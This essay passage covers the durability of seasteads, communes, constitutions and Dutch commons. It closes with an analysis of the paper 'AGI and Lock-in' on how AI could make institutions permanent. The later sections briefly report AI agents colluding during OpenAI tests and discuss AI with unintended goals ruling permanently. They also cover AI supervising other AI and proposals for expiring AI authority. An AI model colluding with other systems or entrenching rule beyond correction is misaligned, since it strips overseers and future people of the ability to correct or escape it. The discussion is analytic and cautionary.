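Each of the four projects needed something only outsiders could give. Minerva and the Thai hut needed a navy to leave them alone, the Polynesian island needed a lagoon, and the Satoshi needed an insurer. Governments can also stop a project at sea by pressuring people on land. In the 1960s, pirate radio ships broadcast to Britain from outside its waters. Britain banned British companies from advertising on them, which cost the stations much of their income without anyone having to board a ship.

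A seastead is much less likely to lose something it depends on if it has more than one supplier. Suppose it needs a port, a flag, insurance, supplies and a communications link, and that each comes from one provider with a 5% chance of withdrawing in any year. The chance of losing at least one is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% a year. That is higher than the 16% yearly chance that a secular commune in nineteenth-century America would dissolve. If the seastead had two independent providers of everything, it would lose both providers of the same thing in only about 1% of years. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why the Bajau Laut did well with several lords to choose from.

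In practice, a seastead's providers are not fully independent of one another. The marine insurers that Ocean Builders approached belong to an international group whose members share large claims, so one member's doubts are likely to worry the others. A government can also pressure all of a seastead's providers at once.

In 1967 Roy Bates, a pirate broadcaster, declared an old wartime fort off the English coast to be the Principality of Sealand. It still exists because Britain has mostly left it alone, even after extending its territorial sea around the fort in 1987. But hardly anyone has ever lived there, and a larger settlement might have been harder to ignore.

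### Small budgets and early technology

Defenders reply that these were cheap first attempts. Koch compares his floating homes to the Model T, the car that made driving affordable. Joe Quirk, the Seasteading Institute's president, is quoted in Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia* as saying that such homes may "lead to wider adoption". Friedman expects seasteaders to work within the existing system for another 10 to 30 years, until they are numerous enough to change it.

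A $150,000 hut is poor evidence about what a large platform could do, and the hut withstood the waves well. Short-lived projects can also change the law on land, since European governments eventually allowed the commercial radio that pirate stations had offered. But better engineering would not have saved any of the four projects, because each ended with a legal or political decision. More money might have got the Satoshi insured, but it would probably not have reassured Thailand, whose navy was worried about the settlement that might follow the hut. A seastead may be most at risk at a medium size, when it is large enough to alarm a government but too small to bargain with one.

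A much richer project may soon test the argument about budgets. On 17 November 2026 Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, disclosed a seastead called SLAB with a design life of 1,000 years. Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026) quotes him saying that he and some friends funded it "at a $1B valuation back in 2017". He wants it to host industries such as oil refining, metal processing and medical research, and admits it "still has a long way to go".

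In *Palmer Luckey says his SLAB seastead is 'way cooler' than a floating data center*, Dent (2026) calls SLAB a "lawless city state", but Luckey spoke only of escaping state and local laws. American states' waters mostly end three nautical miles from the coast, while federal authority reaches much further. SLAB may face state rules even beyond that limit, since federal law applies the nearest state's rules to oil platforms fixed to the seabed when it has none of its own. Luckey's aim is therefore far more modest than Friedman's. It is also more realistic, because he presents SLAB as a way to strengthen American industry, which gives the federal government a reason to protect it.

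### Whether AI would make seasteads independent

Nobody has tried to run a seastead with advanced AI, so we can only infer what effects it would have. Robots could remove some of the dependence that made life on the Thai hut awkward. Elwartowski thought that a home 200 miles out would need planning "like a Mars mission", with spare parts for everything. An automated workshop could make many of those parts, and machines could fish, grow food and purify water. A seastead without a human crew might also need less insurance, though it could still leak oil or drift into another ship.

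But the AI would create a new dependency on chip suppliers. One company, Nvidia, designs most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. After an embargo, a seastead could keep running for some years on the chips it already had, but they would gradually fail. If AI were advancing quickly, they would be out of date long before that.

A data centre at sea would need far more power than the Thai hut, which ran on six solar panels with a combined peak of 1.2 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 500 megawatts of panels, assuming that they average a fifth of their peak output over day and night. At 200 watts per square metre, the panels would cover 2.5 square kilometres of sea, and the data centre would also need batteries for the night. The alternatives are fuel deliveries or a reactor, and few companies could supply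 a reactor without a government's approval. The data centre's internet link would come from a cable that lands in some country or from one of a few satellite companies, and that country or company could cut it off in seconds.

A data centre that sells its services also needs customers. In 2000 the company HavenCo began renting servers on Sealand to people who wanted their data beyond the reach of governments. It attracted few customers and went offline in 2008. Governments could discourage customers by punishing companies on land that bought computing from an outlaw platform, much as Britain discouraged the pirates' advertisers. A seastead that used its AI only for itself would avoid this problem, but it would need another source of income.

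Companies plan to put computing at sea, but apparently not to escape the law. *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (Uko, September 2026) describes a 100-megawatt ship that would combine a data centre, a power station and a desalination plant. A ship that supplies homes on shore has to stay on good terms with the government there. Luckey objected to press plans to call SLAB a floating AI data centre.

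Plans for computing in orbit are larger. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These companies want to use orbit for its nearly constant sunlight, and they are working through national regulators.

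Space also offers less legal freedom than the sea. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do there and requires them to authorise and supervise it. The country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Police can't easily board a satellite, but its owners, engineers, ground stations and the factories that make its replacements are all on Earth. Only a few countries can launch those replacements. A company could register in a lenient country, as many shipowners do, but still be unable to find anyone willing to sell it a rocket.

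An AI-run seastead could copy the Bajau Laut by buying chips and connections from rival powers, such as the United States and China, so that neither could shut it down alone. This might work for a community that used AI to farm fish and teach its children. It would be much less likely to work for one whose AI could design weapons or break into other countries' computers, because both powers would have a reason to stop it.

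## Rules that change too easily and rules that cannot change

A community has to decide how its rules can change. If members can rewrite everything at the next meeting, nobody can rely on a promise. New Harmony's members adopted a constitution based on equality, and two weeks later they asked Robert Owen to take charge. But if the rules can never change, members and their children have to live with the founders' mistakes.

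### Blueprints and piecemeal reform

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper described two ways of reforming a society. Utopian engineers draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and try to build all of it. Piecemeal engineers pick a pressing problem, try a remedy such as a new kind of health insurance, and adjust it if it doesn't work. Popper wanted the institutions of an open society to share the critical spirit of natural science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

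Popper objected that blueprints make it hard to learn from mistakes. Owen changed property, pay and schooling at New Harmony all at once, and people have argued ever since about which change did the damage. A blueprint also takes so long to carry out that the next generation may no longer want the result. Popper expected that its builders would then silence their critics rather than abandon the plan.

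MacAskill doubts that piecemeal reform can set priorities among many huge problems at once. He compares it to climbing by always stepping upwards, which may leave you on a low hill when the way to a higher one first leads down. Popper's rule for ranking problems was to relieve the worst suffering first, but that works better for poverty, which people can see, than for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

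Speed is a harder problem for Popper's method, because reformers have to see the result of one step before they take the next. If progress is as fast as MacAskill expects, the results of a five-year reform could be decades out of date when they arrive. Tristan Katz, a reader of MacAskill's essay, argued that the priority should therefore be to delay superintelligence until people can control it. A delay would also give piecemeal reformers time to learn. Another reader, Jonas Hallgren, replied that Katz's argument depends on whether anyone can slow the technology down.

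### Why the second generation leaves or reforms

Founders choose their community, but their children are born into it. If only one person in a thousand would enjoy life in a strict commune, nearly all the founders will be such people, but most of their children will not. The children also know how tiresome a rule is but may never have seen the problem it was meant to solve. And the founders hold the interesting jobs, so a capable twenty-year-old might wait decades to run the farm. Some of the young leave, and others stay and press for changes. Miller concludes that a solid majority of American communities end with the founding generation or soon after.

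The Hutterites deal with part of this problem by dividing their colonies. According to Peaceful Societies, a colony prepares to divide when it has about 130 to 150 members. It buys land elsewhere, and half the members move there. In some colonies both halves pack and then draw lots to decide which leaves, so nobody gains by giving one half the better tools. The new colony needs its own preacher and farm manager, which creates responsible jobs for younger members. The Hutterites founded three colonies in the United States in the 1870s and now have about 500, so the number has doubled roughly every 19 years.

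Hutterite colonies split when they grow, but they have no way to split over a disagreement. Both halves of a divided colony keep the old rules, so dividing does little for members who want different ones. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men whom a colony had expelled for joining another church had no right to a share of its property.

The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, could not maintain their numbers through births. If a typical member joined at 25 and died at 65, a village of 100 needed two or three new lifelong members every year. If only one recruit in ten stayed for life, the village needed 25 recruits a year. The Shakers took in many orphans, but most left when they grew up. In the later nineteenth century, factories and cities offered adults other ways to make a living, and the villages began to close.

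Allowing marriage might have saved the Shaker villages, but their founder, Ann Lee, had taught that sex was the root of human sin, so Shakers could not abandon celibacy without abandoning their faith. Catholic religious orders have the same rule but have lasted much longer because they can recruit the children of millions of Catholic families. The Shakers had no comparable population outside their villages to recruit from.

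Amana's members changed a rule that seemed almost as basic when they ended communal ownership. They belonged to a German religious movement that dated from 1714, and they lived communally in seven Iowa villages. By the early 1930s they had heavy debts, their mills had burned down some years before, and young people were leaving. In 1932, after a committee consulted the members, they turned the common property into a company, gave every adult a voting share, and separated the church from the business. Their movement had existed for more than a century before it adopted communal property, so they could give up communal ownership and keep their faith.

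Donald Pitzer's theory of developmental communalism treats such a change as growth, and a movement that refuses to make it may die. Altus notes in an article for the Foundation for Intentional Community that Amana still buries its dead in order of death, without family plots, as a sign of equality.

The theory can excuse too many failures, since almost every failed commune influenced somebody. A fairer test is whether the members chose the change and kept what they valued most. Amana passes this test, but Oneida passes only partly, because its members gave up communal property after their founder had fled and they could not agree on anything else. Founders could make a change like Amana's possible by stating in advance which rules express the community's purpose and which are only means to it.

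### National constitutions

Countries also have to choose how easily their basic rules can change, and they provide much more data than communes do. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. The average constitution lasted 17 years. About half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. The risk of ending was highest at around ten and 35 years. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions.

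Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated ease of amendment from each constitution's formal procedure, such as the majority it required. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was fairly hard to amend. Constitutions that let a court review laws also lasted longer, probably because judges can adapt an old text to new conditions. In democracies, approval by voters or an elected convention also helped a constitution last.

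One explanation is that leaders who can't amend a constitution replace it. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru lacked the legislative support to amend theirs, so they oversaw new constitutions that extended the president's term. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, presidents got amendments that allowed them to run again, and the constitutions survived. But if a constitution survives because it gives the president more time in office, its survival is weak evidence that it limits power. Likewise, a founder who could easily amend a commune's rules would do that rather than replace them.

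The effect of the amendment procedure is also uncertain. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that a country's habits of amendment predicted constitutional change better than its formal rules did. The United States Constitution is very hard to amend, yet it is the oldest national constitution still in force.

Norway's constitution of 1814, the second oldest, makes amendment slow without making it especially difficult. One parliament proposes a change and the next votes on it after an election, which gives voters a chance to remove politicians who want to change the rules for their own benefit. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Norwegians have made 316 amendments in 67 different years. The article describes a paper in which Ginsburg and James Melton call Norway's constitution a better model than the US one, though Norway's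 foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper.

### Four hundred Dutch commons

Dutch farmers managed shared pasture, woodland and peat through associations called commons, which were among the most durable self-governing institutions on record. Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400 of them in *Eco-evolutionary perspectives on emergence, dispersion and dissolution of historical Dutch commons*. The commons lasted 371 years on average, ranging from nine years to 1,110.

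The table converts these results into yearly risks, assuming a constant risk as before.

| Institution | Result | Implied yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|---|
| National constitutions, all | Half gone by age 18 | 3.8% |
| National constitutions, fairly hard to amend | 13% reach 50 | 4.0% |
| National constitutions, fairly easy to amend | 70% reach 50 | 0.7% |
| Dutch commons | Average life 371 years | 0.3% |

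By this measure, secular communes in nineteenth-century America were about sixty times as likely as Dutch commons to end in a given year. The real difference is probably smaller, because a common that failed quickly may have left no records. The commons also had an advantage few communes share. The right to use the land usually belonged to particular farms, so whoever inherited or bought a farm had a practical reason to keep the common going.

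The farmers often changed their rules. Farjam, De Moor and colleagues (2020), in *Shared patterns in long-term dynamics of commons as institutions for collective action*, counted 3,775 rule-making decisions in 18 Dutch and English commons, an average of 210 each over 245 years. Most made many rules early, fewer in the middle of their lives, and many again near the end. Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021), in *Comparisons of historical Dutch commons inform about the long-term dynamics*, looked more closely at nine Dutch commons and found that busy and quiet periods of rule-making alternated, at different times in different commons. This suggests that each assembly was mostly responding to local problems. Both studies included only commons with at least two centuries of records, so they can't show whether making many rules early helped a common survive.

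Flexibility did not protect the commons from the state. In the nineteenth century the Dutch government passed laws to break up the commons because it wanted private owners to cultivate the land. Farmers at Raalterwoold protested that each share would be less than half a hectare, too little to make up for the grazing they lost. High taxes on uncultivated land put the common into debt, and in 1841 it was ordered to sell most of what remained. Closures across the region peaked around 1850. A common founded in 1700 therefore had little chance of lasting more than about 150 years, however well its members ran it.

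### How AI could make an institution permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

The institution must first preserve its goals exactly. Writing preserves a founder's words, but nobody can ask a dead founder how those words apply to a new situation. A stored AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, as could a digital copy of a founder's brain if anyone learns to make one. Computers can also correct damaged data by comparing copies. If each copy of an item has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once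 in 100,000. Keeping copies in many places protects them against anything short of a worldwide disaster.

The institution also needs AI systems that will carry out those goals faithfully. The systems' own goals might shift as they learn, so the institution would keep an original version that had learned nothing since its creation. For an important decision, it could start several copies of that version, brief each one differently and follow the majority. It could regularly reset its other AI systems to a tested state and have some of them supervise others. If a philosophical argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from encountering it.

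Finally, the institution has to survive outside threats. The paper assumes that most of the world's military and economic powers agree to create it and let it defend itself. It could then run loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and use them to watch anyone who might build weapons or a rival institution. It could survive an asteroid strike or a volcanic winter by using energy that doesn't come from the sun. The main threat it might not survive is an alien civilisation of similar strength.

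### Doubts about permanent institutions

The second step is the weakest, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody yet knows how to build AI that reliably keeps the goals its designers intend, and the agents that colluded during OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show how far off this is. The paper argues that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's companies because it could ban faster rivals. It could then use AI of roughly human ability and test it for as long as it liked. If people deployed advanced AI without solving the problem, AI with unintended goals would probably end up ruling, and its rule could also be permanent.

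Comparing copies removes only errors that arise independently in each copy. If the original system misunderstood its founders, every copy would repeat the mistake, a majority vote would confirm it, and the institution would preserve a goal that nobody had chosen. Even a correct copy would face questions its founders never considered. For example, a system told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a digital person who makes a million copies of herself gets a million votes.

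The paper concedes that almost nobody might choose to create an institution that they could not change later, but they could reach the same result gradually. A government might first secure its position for a few decades, then use what it had learned to extend that to centuries, without ever deciding to make its values permanent. Even if the chance of this were only 0.1% a year, it would be about 63% over a thousand years. The chance would stay low only if people had reliably ruled out permanent rule, which would itself require some very stable rules.

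The paper claims only that such an institution is feasible and says little about how likely it is. Rival powers would have to trust one another enough to create it, or one would have to defeat the rest. AI might make agreement easier, because rivals could jointly build a system to enforce their compromise. The system would help them keep the peace, but it could also bind people born much later to the terms of that compromise.

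### What failure used to prevent

The paper lists four things that have ended governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that changed people's values, and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies, and one that relied on AI would not need soldiers who might rebel. The paper also cites an estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, so ageing may matter less than one would expect.

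The same reasoning applies to the communities in earlier sections, though the paper does not discuss them.

| What ended or changed a community | Example | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| The founder lost authority or died | Oneida | Keep applying the founder's wishes indefinitely |
| Too few members joined or stayed | The Shakers | Do the work without them |
| The leader's helpers turned on one another | Rajneeshpuram | Replace the helpers |
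| Money ran out | Brook Farm | Run farms and factories that pay for themselves |
| Younger members wanted different rules | Amana | Enforce the old rules anyway |
| A stronger state stepped in | The Dutch commons | Nothing, unless the institution is stronger than every state |

This reverses the usual lesson of failed communes. Most of the problems in the table kept communes from lasting as long as their founders wanted, but they also freed people from bad leaders and let the next generation try something else. An AI-run Shaker village could keep its fields planted and its rule of celibacy in force after the last Shaker had died. That would do little harm in one village, but nobody could escape a world government that kept its rules in force this way.

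The last row of the table shows why size matters. A single community, however automated, would still face a state or federation that could intervene. The federation that protects everyone's right to leave would have no higher authority above it, so it needs the strongest provisions for changing its rules, even though it is also the institution that most needs to last.

### Making rules correctable

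*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This compromise is attractive, but citizens would then depend on the vote being fair. When an election was rigged in past states, citizens could strike, revolt or emigrate. None of these would be effective in a perfectly stable state, so its citizens would need several separate ways to force a change, run by people who didn't owe their positions to one another.

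Expiry dates would force people to reconsider the rules. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He calculated from European life tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* reports that half of all constitutions last no more than 19 years anyway.

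Elkins and colleagues think replacing constitutions often would do more harm than good. Citizens need time to learn what a constitution requires before they can help enforce it, and each rewriting gives powerful people a chance to shape the rules in their own favor. Countries with long-lived constitutions also tend to be stable democracies, though the stability may be why the constitutions last. These arguments are strong against letting a whole constitution expire at once but weaker against letting particular powers expire. From 1689, for example, the English Parliament kept the rest of the constitution in place but renewed the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time, so no king could lawfully keep an army for long without Parliament's approval.

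An AI system's authority could expire in the same way, but the law alone would not be enough, because the software could keep running after its mandate had ended. The system might need new digital keys every few years from several bodies, each of which could refuse. Designers would also have to decide what happens if the bodies can't agree. If all enforcement stopped, the strongest group could take over. A safer default would be for the system to keep performing a short list of basic duties, such as preventing the spread of weapons.

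Giving an institution its powers in stages would limit the damage from an early mistake. A new federation might begin by settling disputes between communities, and gain the power to use force only after ten years and a second vote. Each stage would make the institution stronger, as in the gradual route to permanent rule, but people would have to approve each stage, and the earlier powers would lapse if they didn't. Such votes would be worthless if the federation already controlled the voters' income or information.

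Small trials come closest to Popper's method, but they may end too soon. A five-year trial of a constitution would end before the risk first peaks at around ten years, and it would reveal nothing about the second generation. AI can speed up research, but a child still takes about twenty years to grow up and decide whether to stay. A community that wants to know whether its rules suit the people born under them has to wait that long and keep the rules open to change in the meantime.

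A right to split would let dissenters try different rules without winning over the majority. The Hutterites show that it works best when everyone agrees on how to divide the property before any quarrel. Each side could take a copy of the software, but land and computing power would be harder to divide. Some splits would also be dangerous. A group that left with advanced weapons could threaten everyone else, and one that settled in a distant solar system might be impossible to call back. The right would therefore need a few exceptions, and the federation would be tempted to add more.

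One way to balance these needs is to make powers easier to remove than to add. A federation might need a two-thirds vote both before and after an election to gain a new power, but only a simple majority to lose one. A ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation would need an exception, because a brief majority against it could do permanent harm. Repealing that ban could require the same two votes as adding a power.
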